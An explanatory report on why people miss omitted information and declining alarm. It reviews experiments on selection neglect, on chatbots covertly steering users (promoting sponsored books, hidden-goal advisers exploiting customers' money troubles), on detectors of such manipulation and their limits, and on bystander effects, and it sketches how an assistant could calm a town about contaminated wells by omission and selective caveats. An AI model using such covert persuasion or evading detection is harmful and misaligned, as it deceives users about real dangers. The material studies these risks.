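Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders tended to disclose favourable information and withhold the rest. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The unravelling was incomplete because senders correctly expected to benefit from hiding bad news.

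Marketing experiments support the same conclusion. Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should* reports that people were far too forgiving when sellers deliberately left things out. Some who noticed a gap still did not suspect the seller of hiding anything unless the experimenters strongly flagged the omission. VoxEU concludes that governments should help customers understand "the sound of silence."

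Misplaced trust in the other player could explain some of these results. Enke ruled this out by having a computer program provide the information, following a rule that every participant knew. In a laboratory at the University of Bonn, the program drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants could earn up to €18 for estimating the average. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed them the other numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants could not begin until they had correctly answered questions about the rule.

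In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Those who had guessed "above" could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and so were 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6, or 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. A comparison group saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average answer was 109.8. The people who had to infer the missing numbers averaged 119.4, about halfway between 110 and 130.

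Few people consistently gave halfway answers, though. Based on participants' most typical answers, Enke found that about 60% were best described as either fully correct or completely ignoring what they had not seen. Of the 150 who were not close to correct, 51 ignored it completely. Most of the others varied from round to round but also leaned towards ignoring it. In the comparison group, 80% were fully correct.

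Enke concludes that people averaged only the numbers they saw because the missing ones mostly never came to mind. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, since almost 80% of participants gave the right answer when asked what the average would be if all the numbers were above 100, or all below. In another version, the program chose at random which four of eight numbers to show, so the visible ones were a fair sample. The best estimate was still closer to 100 than the average of the visible numbers, because the four unseen numbers would average about 100. Many people again averaged only what they saw, so the difficulty of understanding selection can't fully explain the mistake.

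Further versions showed what reduces the error. In the figures below, 0 is the correct answer and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers entirely.

| Change to the task | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Estimating one average at a time instead of two | Little change on average (0.42, compared with 0.49) |
| Six earlier rounds with feedback on the true answer | No sign of improvement |
| A hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown | Average error fell from 0.50 to 0.30 |
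| Simpler numbers | Fell by 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Two numbers to average instead of six | Fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 |

The missing number was always 70, so it was no easier to work out in the last two versions than in the harder version they were compared with. People made fewer mistakes because they had less other calculation to do. If that applies outside the laboratory, a letter full of technical figures may stop residents from asking which wells it leaves out, even if they understand every figure in it. But the hint shows that a simple reminder can help. A notice next to the company's average saying that the company had withheld the results for individual wells might help more than another page of data.

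This kind of neglect can lower alarm in a way that silence alone cannot. A listener who hears nothing and never thinks about it keeps her original worry. But if the company publishes readings only for the nine clean wells, a resident who averages what she sees will conclude that the town's water is clean. Neglect can also cause overestimates, as it did for participants whose program showed them mostly high numbers. Someone whose feed shows every burglary and no quiet streets will be too afraid of crime.

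### Missing facts about a single thing

Consumer psychologists have found a related error, called omission neglect, in which people overlook missing facts about one thing, such as the battery life of a phone, rather than missing cases. Someone who knows only two of a phone's ten important features should hold a moderate opinion of it without much confidence. People instead form opinions that are too extreme and too confident for the little they know, and that often barely depend on how many facts they have. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, reports three experiments on why this happens.

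*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* found that people were more likely to notice missing information without prompting when they were judging something near rather than distant, and when they were thinking concretely rather than abstractly. A resident may therefore notice that a report on her own kitchen tap doesn't mention solvents, but overlook the same gap in a report on the region's groundwater over the next 30 years.

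Noticing the gap may not be enough. *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) describes how people who detect missing information often fill it in with a guess, which makes them feel that they know more than they do. A resident who sees that the letter omits the three wells might assume that they are like the other nine. She would be as calm as someone who never noticed the omission, and perhaps harder to persuade of any danger.

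None of these studies concerns a hidden danger. Someone choosing a phone has little reason to think about what the seller has left out. A frightened parent might search every line of the company's letter, but suppression works by keeping the parent from becoming frightened. Spotting an omission is also a different task from noticing that a chatbot is steering a conversation, because the chatbot's user can at least read what it says.

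### Would experience correct the mistake?

Laboratory participants had some advantages over the town's residents. Enke told them the exact rule the program used to leave things out, and the missing numbers were easy to work out. He expects selection to be much harder to correct for in real life. Residents don't know what rule their feed follows. They may not even know that there is a question about solvents, whereas Grossman's buyers can at least see the box.

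On the other hand, laboratory tasks last under an hour and have low stakes, whereas residents have years to think about their water and much more to lose. More time would probably help somewhat, since participants who took longer did better, but the relationship was weak. Taken at face value, it implies that someone who ignored the missing numbers would need about four more minutes per task to get the answer right, and participants spent 48 seconds on average. Bursztyn and colleagues raised the stakes for television viewers by offering a larger prize, but this did not lead the viewers to look for better information.

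A resident who notices the missing wells might also correct the error by telling her neighbours. But in an earlier version of Enke's experiment, participants saw the estimates of two others who had received the same information, and mostly kept their own answers even when the others disagreed. A resident who explains what is missing may be more persuasive than a number on a screen, provided her neighbours get to hear her.

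Watching how others fare is also an unreliable check. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) ran an investment game in which players could learn from other people's outcomes, and found strong selection neglect. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so their results make projects in general look too good. It was milder when the players' information was more alike. In the town, if families who fell ill have moved away, the neighbours who remain will look reassuringly healthy.

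Jin and colleagues' results suggest that repeated feedback can make people more suspicious of silence, but six rounds of feedback had no visible effect in Enke's experiment. In both experiments, the feedback came from an experimenter who knew the truth. With some real dangers, people get feedback from the events themselves. If a town floods without warning, its residents learn that the warning system failed, and after ten floods they can count how many it predicted. People exposed to radon don't get this feedback, because those who develop lung cancer decades later can't tell whether radon caused it.

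Without an independent count of the dangers, experience can even make a listener's mistake worse. In the earlier example, the channel reports 20% of real dangers, but the listener thinks it reports 90%. She also estimates that the danger is real in 30% of cases, so she expects 270 warnings in 1,000 cases but hears only 60. She could conclude that the channel hides most dangers, or that dangers are rarer than she thought. Both explanations fit, because 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 and 1,000 × 0.067 × 0.90 both come to about 60. If she still trusts the channel, she will lower her estimate of how often dangers are real from 30% to 6.7%. Warnings will then arrive about as often as she expects, and every one will be true, so nothing she hears will surprise her.

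Repeated silence can also mislead someone who knows the correct reporting rate. Suppose the company reveals 20% of lasting dangers and decides only once, at the start, whether to reveal each one. After one silent month, the correct probability of danger is 0.255. After twelve it is still 0.255, because the later months add no information. A resident who thinks the company makes a new decision each month, with a 20% chance of revealing the danger each time, will grow more reassured with each silent month. After a year, she will put the probability at about 0.03. Readers of a feed that permanently demotes an article would make the same mistake if they assumed that important news always gets through eventually.

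## Do people notice when a chatbot steers them?

In most experiments so far, people have not noticed when a chatbot pushed them towards a conclusion. So a resident who asks a chatbot about her water may not notice if it steers her, even though she can read everything it tells her.

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five leading language models. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the books "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

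| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

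Detection accuracy combines the answers to two questions. Participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, while everyone who had perceived no bias scored zero. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported bias and their answers were 80.1% correct, which gives a detection accuracy of 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). With the subtle chatbot, 14.6% reported bias and their answers were 68% correct. Most people noticed no bias with either chatbot, but those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting.

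Even the 14.6% overstates how visible the subtle chatbot's bias was, because some people report bias whatever they are shown. Among participants who reported bias, search page users were right only 24.4% of the time and neutral chatbot users only 37.6%. Dividing each group's accuracy score by its figure implies that about 12% of search page users and 10% of neutral chatbot users reported bias. A survey of chatbot users would therefore find almost as many complaints about the neutral chatbot as about the subtle one. The researchers also asked every participant directly about bias, which nobody does after an ordinary conversation.

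### What the persuasive chatbots wrote

The models used superlatives and emotional language far more often for sponsored books than for other books, and wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book. They also played down the other books, whose descriptions were 55 percentage points more likely to include caveats or warnings and 42 points more likely to be flat and perfunctory. The models often embellished but rarely made things up outright, and invention was only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

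Making the other books look worse was more closely linked to a sponsored choice than praise was. Conversations with more caveats about the other books were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, followed by those with more perfunctory descriptions of them. The models chose when to use each tactic, so the link may partly reflect differences between the people they were talking to.

An assistant could treat evidence of danger the way these models treated the unsponsored books. If a resident asked about the solvent, it could attach a caveat to each test result, describe the local reporter's article in one flat sentence and write three paragraphs about the water company's 4,000 tests a year.

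### What people did when they found out

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, so people who had been talked into a choice valued it about as much as people who had not. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models generated genuine conviction. That seems too strong, since most people in every group took the dollar.

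The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points with each of the three persuasive chatbots, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly at all with the search page. About one in seven people who had kept a book chosen with a persuasive chatbot now gave it up. Most of the influence remained after people learned about it. A resident who learned that a chatbot had misled her about her family's water would have a much stronger reason to reconsider than someone who had chosen a slightly unsuitable novel.

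### Advisers with hidden goals

Other experiments have given chatbots a goal that works against the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes one by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people asked an AI adviser about decisions such as which weight-loss medication to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. One adviser was neutral, one had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and one had the same goal plus a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with hidden goals raised the odds of preferring the inferior option five- to eightfold.

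In the financial decisions, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the adviser with a hidden goal and 78.9% for the one that also had the tactics. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 87.2%, 86.5% and 75.6%. Someone can find an adviser helpful and still suspect it of bias, so these ratings measure satisfaction more than detection. They suggest that the tactics put some people off. The tactics also added little, since *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adviser with only a hidden goal was nearly as effective.

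In a smaller study, described in AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots: an ordinary one, one that slipped in undisclosed ads, or one that labelled its ads. The researchers concluded that people probably wouldn't notice the undisclosed ads.

People may even prefer an assistant that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model moved beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants rated it as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy theory, and afterwards they trusted AI more.

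Telling that model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The same rule would probably protect people less against a chatbot that suppresses their sense of danger, because reassuring facts about a real danger are often much easier to find than accurate evidence for a false conspiracy theory. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that nine out of twelve wells are clean without mentioning the other three.

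Writing assistants can also change their users' views, as an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found. If a resident used such an assistant to warn her neighbours about the water, it could soften her wording, and the weaker warning would reach people who had never used the assistant.

### How strong is open persuasion?

The largest study of chatbot persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

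When the researchers followed up a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. If that holds generally, a 10-point shift would shrink to about 4 points. A worried person calmed by one conversation might regain much of her worry within weeks, but she might also go back to the same assistant.

Information about the user made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive the models were, adding less than half a point on average. Supplying more information in their replies had a much larger effect, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Those inaccuracies should make the persuasion easier for fact-checkers to catch, unless a model persuades by choosing among true statements.

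In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each, but the AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a study of 19,145 people, found that leading models were also more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

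These studies mostly measure whether people move towards a particular view, but suppression may only require making people less sure of a view they already hold. In the preprint *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, GPT-4 tried to either strengthen or weaken the political views of 1,968 people. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no evidence that they could increase it.

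That asymmetry would help someone who wanted to create doubt about a danger, as the tobacco companies did. But a chatbot might just as easily make a resident more worried by weakening her confidence that her water is safe. People who already hold a firm view may have little room to become more confident, which could explain part of the result.

### Does hiding the influence weaken it?

In the book experiment, telling the chatbot to be subtle made its influence harder to detect mainly by making it weaker. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a persuasive chatbot without that instruction raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points and detection accuracy by 14. The subtle chatbot raised them by 14 and 6 points, so both effects were about 60% smaller. The margins of error are wide, and the researchers tested the two versions a few weeks apart. But their analysis of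 the text supports this reading, because measurable changes in the model's writing accounted for over 90% of the drop in persuasion. The subtle model described the books that weren't sponsored more fully and tailored its pitch less to the user.

Two other results also suggest that stronger AI persuasion is harder to conceal. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were much more persuasive when researchers told them to argue for a side. When the models only supplied information, their ordinary political lean had no detectable effect. In the 2026 contest with debaters, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI systems seem to persuade largely by supplying a great many facts, which a user can hardly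 miss, even if she doesn't recognise this as persuasion.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) made the most direct comparison of covert and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

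The study's abstract doesn't report how many people noticed the covert arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments went unnoticed because they were weak. They may have had little effect because the subject seldom came up. If it came up for only one user in ten, an average shift of 1 point could mean a shift of 10 points among those users and none among the rest. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because chatbots cannot force people into persuasive conversations.

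*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the powerful persuasive effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Their absence is good evidence against a visible wave of AI persuasion, but weaker evidence against covert reassurance, which would lead people to think and do less about a danger and might go unrecorded.

The need for an audience might not limit suppression much. A political persuader has to get people talking about an economic policy, but a resident worried about the solvent will raise the subject herself. The chatbot can then discuss the danger with her at length without revealing that its aim is to calm her. It can't reassure people who never ask, but many of them aren't alarmed in the first place.

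The trade-off may also be weaker when people have no firm opinion. Few participants in the book experiment probably had strong preferences among unfamiliar novels, and subtle persuasion still changed the decisions of about one in seven. People are also less likely to have firm opinions about a newly discovered contaminant than about a tax policy they have argued over for years.

Better training could reduce the trade-off too. Salvi and colleagues instructed ordinary models to be subtle. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used a more powerful method. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a user's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model from about 6 points to about 9. A company could use the same method to choose replies that persuade without arousing suspicion. Nobody in these experiments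 tried that, so how well it would work is unknown.

The book experiment took about 11 minutes. Over months, a user might notice that her assistant always gives her reasons not to worry, or she might come to trust it more. Salvi and colleagues consider both possible.

### Do warnings and labels help?

Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to influence them made little difference in the book experiment. The warning and the "Sponsored" labels together reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and detection accuracy rose only to 35.1%. The researchers suspect that the labels showed people which books were sponsored but didn't help them recognise the model's arguments as persuasion.

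Labelling messages as AI-written does not seem to help either. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that more than 1,500 Americans read public policy messages labelled as written by AI or by a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive whichever label they carried.

A warning about the method of persuasion worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, people who had not read the warning shifted their views by an average of 8.4 points out of 100, and those who had read it shifted about half as much. Also telling people which side the model would argue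 for made no further difference, and the warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and telling them so in advance did not detectably weaken its effect. This may still be consistent with the earlier finding, because the estimate was imprecise. The AI reduced belief by about 11 points without the announcement, and the announcement could plausibly have cut that by 6 points, or slightly more than half. If the studies do conflict, the subject matter could explain it. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for political attitudes than for factual beliefs, which would include a belief that a well is contaminated.

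If a general warning leads a resident to discount a chatbot's misleading reassurance by half, it may also lead her to discount an accurate warning about the solvent. Orchinik and Rand want researchers to test whether people can become more discerning rather than just more sceptical. Their participants also saw the warning just before a single conversation, and most people stop reading a notice they see every day.

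Live alerts have produced the largest effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The screen then tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and users could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the goal it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than the other participants' did.

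In interviews during an earlier stage of the project, one participant said the tags clarified a feeling that the chatbot was pushing, although "I didn't know how." Several others said the tags matched what they had already sensed. People may sense steering more often than they can identify it. However, these participants used a cruder early version of the chatbot, which many recognised as manipulative without help.

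The alert system read the plan that the chatbot made for each tactic before writing its reply. An outsider who wanted to protect a company's customers would not have that plan.

### Can software notice instead?

Smith and colleagues tried to replace the inside information with a language model that read only the conversation, but abandoned the attempt because the model hardly agreed with two human annotators. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as manipulation.

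*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a narrower problem. It studies assistants on company websites that are given an instruction the customer can't see. In one example, an airline passenger says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden instruction, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's lack of money as a reason.

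The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. They recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then made the other option the company's goal. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed that goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or lack of money to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies, so AI developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions.

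Software trained on examples of these replies identified the exploitative ones with 79% accuracy. Ordinary language models given the same task averaged at most 62%, when guessing would give 50%. Because most replies in real life are innocent, most of the software's flags could still be wrong. Suppose 1% of replies are exploitative and the software is right 79% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 replies, it will flag 79 of the 100 exploitative ones and 2,079 of the 9,900 others, so about 96% of its flags will be false alarms. An auditor could still use it to compare companies, since one with many more flags than its rivals would deserve a closer look.

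Proving that a company is responsible is harder. Models sometimes push an option without being told to, and the software could barely distinguish these cases from ones where the company had told the assistant to hide its goal. Given one reply of each kind, it would pick the one with the hidden goal 53% of the time. Training the software on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. An auditor who has seen many ways of hiding a goal therefore has a fair chance of telling the two apart, but may do much worse when the method is new.

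Software that detects manipulative tactics may also fail to measure how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs. Shen and colleagues recorded 1,035 people's conversations with GPT-4o, which in some cases had a hidden goal, and measured how far their beliefs moved. Scores from existing methods of detecting manipulation did not track the size of the change. Language models' direct predictions of the change were more accurate. They had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation.

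A chatbot can suppress a resident's sense of danger by giving a calm answer that leaves out three contaminated wells, without flattering, threatening or exploiting the resident. This makes suppression hard to detect. Jiang and colleagues' software, for example, looks for sentences that use a customer's own troubles to pressure them, and such an answer might contain none.

### From books and politics to danger

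Hardly any of these experiments concerned fear of a danger. Most were about books, shopping, political issues or conspiracy theories. None involved trying to calm people about a real physical hazard and then asking whether they had noticed.

A few studies come close to testing whether people notice when a chatbot plays down a danger. Some of the beliefs that Shen and colleagues' chatbot promoted were reassurances about a risk, such as that companies generally act in their users' best interests or that investing more money is beneficial even when the risk is high. In some of Jiang and colleagues' scenarios, which covered subjects including health and insurance, the company wanted the customer to skip a protective step. The experiment showed that many models would give such advice when instructed to, but not whether real customers would notice or follow it. The same technology can also raise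 alarm. According to the subtitle of *The As-If Machine* (2026), personalised scenarios written by AI can make distant policy risks "feel close".

A health assistant that understated urgency would be a much closer parallel. Someone with chest pain who asks whether to go to hospital has more at stake than someone choosing a novel, so she might question a soothing answer more closely, but she might also badly want to believe it. We can't tell from the experiments above which tendency is stronger. If her pain gets worse, she will at least have a reason to doubt the assistant, while a resident drinking the solvent may have no such reason.

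An assistant might also affect what people do about a danger without making them less worried. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans on inflation and let some of them talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally advised them to cut their spending. Its advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty about inflation largely unchanged. The assistant had no hidden goal, and inflation is a different kind of threat from contaminated water. But a chatbot might similarly persuade a worried resident to wait for the water company's next letter before buying a filter.

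## Would people notice a slow decline in alarm around them?

People can miss a decline in alarm around them even if everyone is paying attention. They judge many dangers partly by how others react, so calm people can keep each other calm. They also compare the present with the recent past, so they may never notice a change spread over decades.

### Calm people in a room full of smoke

In a 1968 study, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people wait in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Kinateder and Warren (2016) summarise the results in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*. Of those who waited alone, 75% reported the smoke. The rate fell to 38% when ordinary participants waited together, and to 10% when a participant waited with two actors who ignored the smoke.

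Nobody told the participants anything false. The actors stayed in the room, which was some evidence that there was no fire, since people usually leave a burning room. When participants wait together without actors, each may hide her own doubts and take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for a shared mistake about what other people think or do.

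Kinateder and Warren ran a similar experiment with a fire alarm, which went off while each of 150 people was matching pictures. Each person was either alone, with an actor who glanced at the alarm and carried on, or with an actor who walked out. Half of them were in a real laboratory, and the other half wore headsets showing a virtual copy of the room, with a computer-generated figure in place of the actor. The table shows how many of the 25 people in each group left.

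| | Alone | Beside someone who stayed | Beside someone who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real room | 17 | 3 | 23 |
| Virtual room | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The computer-generated figure's calm had a weaker effect than a real person's, but it could also influence fewer people, because most people in the virtual room stayed put even without the figure. Many of them thought the alarm was part of the experiment. The researchers had told participants that the figure was a recording of an earlier participant, so they had some reason to treat its behaviour as a real person's, as people do with a convincing fake account.

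Afterwards, everyone rated how much risk they had felt. The ratings did not predict who had left. They also did not differ reliably between people who had been alone and people who had been beside an actor, though the difference fell only just short of statistical significance, so there may have been a small one. Even so, a survey of worry would have missed most of a change that cut the number of people leaving the real room from 17 to 3.

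People are less likely to help when others are present, but the effect is weaker when the danger is obvious. In *Bystander Effect*, Barleben and O’Mahony cite a 1981 review in which people helped more often when alone in 48 of 56 comparisons. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognise those faster. It was larger when the bystanders were actors who stayed passive, or were present only virtually, than when they were ordinary participants.

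An earlier experiment by Fischer shows how much the clarity of the danger can matter. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those who had company went to help. Real fights seem to be similar. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an analysis of security footage from three countries in which someone intervened in nine out of ten incidents.

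Most of this research is about helping a stranger, but the smoke and fire alarm experiments are closer to testing whether people protect themselves. The solvent in the town's water is more ambiguous than smoke or an alarm, so a resident would have even more reason to look at what her neighbours are doing.

### Worry that other people can't see

People often misjudge how worried others are. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 Americans what share of the country was at least somewhat concerned about climate change. The average guess was 43%, and the true figure was 66%. Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed too low, as did people in every state.

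Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports an apparently larger gap, based on interviews with more than 143,000 people in 140 countries. In high-income countries, 49% of adults considered climate change a very serious threat to their country, but only 20% thought most others did. Gallup's *Wealthy Nations Don't See Their Own Climate Anxiety* gives figures of 51% and 10% for the United States. Other groups of countries showed gaps of five points or less.

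These figures probably exaggerate the mistake. If 49% of people call the threat very serious, someone is right to say that most people don't. The American majority is only 51%, which is easy to miss. Sparkman and colleagues asked for a percentage, which makes their result easier to interpret.

Even so, part of the error may have little to do with climate change. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes surveys by Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one survey, 37% of participants said they would give 1% of their household income to a conservation charity, but only 4% did. On average, participants guessed that 34% of the others were willing to give and 23% had given. People tend to guess towards the middle, so they underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones.

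This habit would also hide a decline. The true figures in that survey are 33 points apart, but the guesses are only 11 points apart. If people's guesses responded to changes over time in the same way, they would see only a third of any fall in their neighbours' concern. Sparkman and colleagues also mention that people's beliefs about public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion. Residents who thought their neighbours were still worried would have less reason to calm down themselves, so the lag might slow a decline as well as hide it.

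### How a few calm voices can silence a worried town

People who underestimate how worried others are may stay quiet, and their silence then leads others to make the same mistake. Suppose 100 households use a town's message board, and all have privately begun to worry about the water. Each posts one message a week, either a warning or something ordinary. Ten households will post a warning whatever the others do. The other 90 will post one only when warnings make up a large enough share of the messages they see, and each 10-percentage-point increase in that share persuades nine more of them.

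The first ten warnings persuade nine more households to give their own, the resulting 19 persuade others, and eventually all 100 households give warnings. Now suppose someone adds automated accounts that each post one cheerful message a week.

| Automated accounts | Households that end up posting warnings | Worried households that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 55 | 45 |
| 25 | 36 | 64 |
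| 100 | 18 | 82 |

With 25 automated accounts, the process stops at 36 warnings. These make up 29% of the 125 messages, enough to persuade only 26 of the 90 waiting households to post one. The first few accounts cause most of the drop in warnings, and their messages don't have to mention water. A feed that replaced one warning in five with another message would have the same effect as the 25 accounts. All 100 households are as worried as before, but each silent one sees that fewer than a third of the messages on the board are warnings and may conclude that hardly anyone shares its worry.

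The result depends heavily on how closely people follow one another. If an extra 10 percentage points led only three households, rather than nine, to speak up, 14 would speak up without any automated accounts and 13 would if there were 25 automated accounts. Most households would then be silent for their own reasons.

Experiments on climate change suggest that the weaker influence may be more realistic. When Tiede and colleagues told some participants that 68% of people were willing to donate, those participants said they were more willing themselves, but there was no obvious effect on what they gave. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* reports a German study that also found little effect on beliefs and intentions. But people have had decades to form a view on climate change, and a donation is private. Residents deciding whether to mention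 a new contaminant in public may depend more on what others are saying, as people in Ireland did when deciding whether to test for radon.

### A standard that moves

To notice a slow decline in alarm, a person would have to remember how worried her neighbours used to be, even if she could see perfectly how worried they are now. The best measurement of how quickly people's sense of normal changes comes from a study of Twitter posts about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion posts written in the United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted the posts that mentioned the weather in each county each week and compared the counts with local temperatures going back to the 1980s.

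People commented more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. But where the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, they no longer remarked on it. Comments about unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise and comes only from humid places. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

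People had stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, but they had not gotten used to them. Their posts on other subjects were still gloomier in very cold or hot, humid weeks, even after five to ten years of exposure. Moore and colleagues also applied the moving standard to climate projections that assume high emissions. The United States warms a great deal in these projections, but the average year is only slightly warmer than people would expect, and about a quarter of years are cooler than they would expect.

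Someone who tweets about the weather finds it worth mentioning but may not be alarmed by it. News organisations wrote under 5% of the posts, but their coverage may have influenced what other people noticed. The researchers also expect storms, droughts, wildfires and floods to be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

If people judge their neighbours' worry by a similar standard, a slow decline could continue indefinitely without standing out. Suppose worry in the town falls by one point a year on a 100-point scale, and a resident compares it with the average of two to eight years ago. That average equals the level of five years ago, so after the first eight years worry always looks five points below normal, whether it has fallen by 10 points or by 40. A sudden drop of 40 points would be obvious at first, but the new level would seem normal within eight years. Nobody has tested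 whether people's memory of their neighbours' moods works like their memory of the weather, and it may well be worse, since a mood is harder to observe than a temperature.

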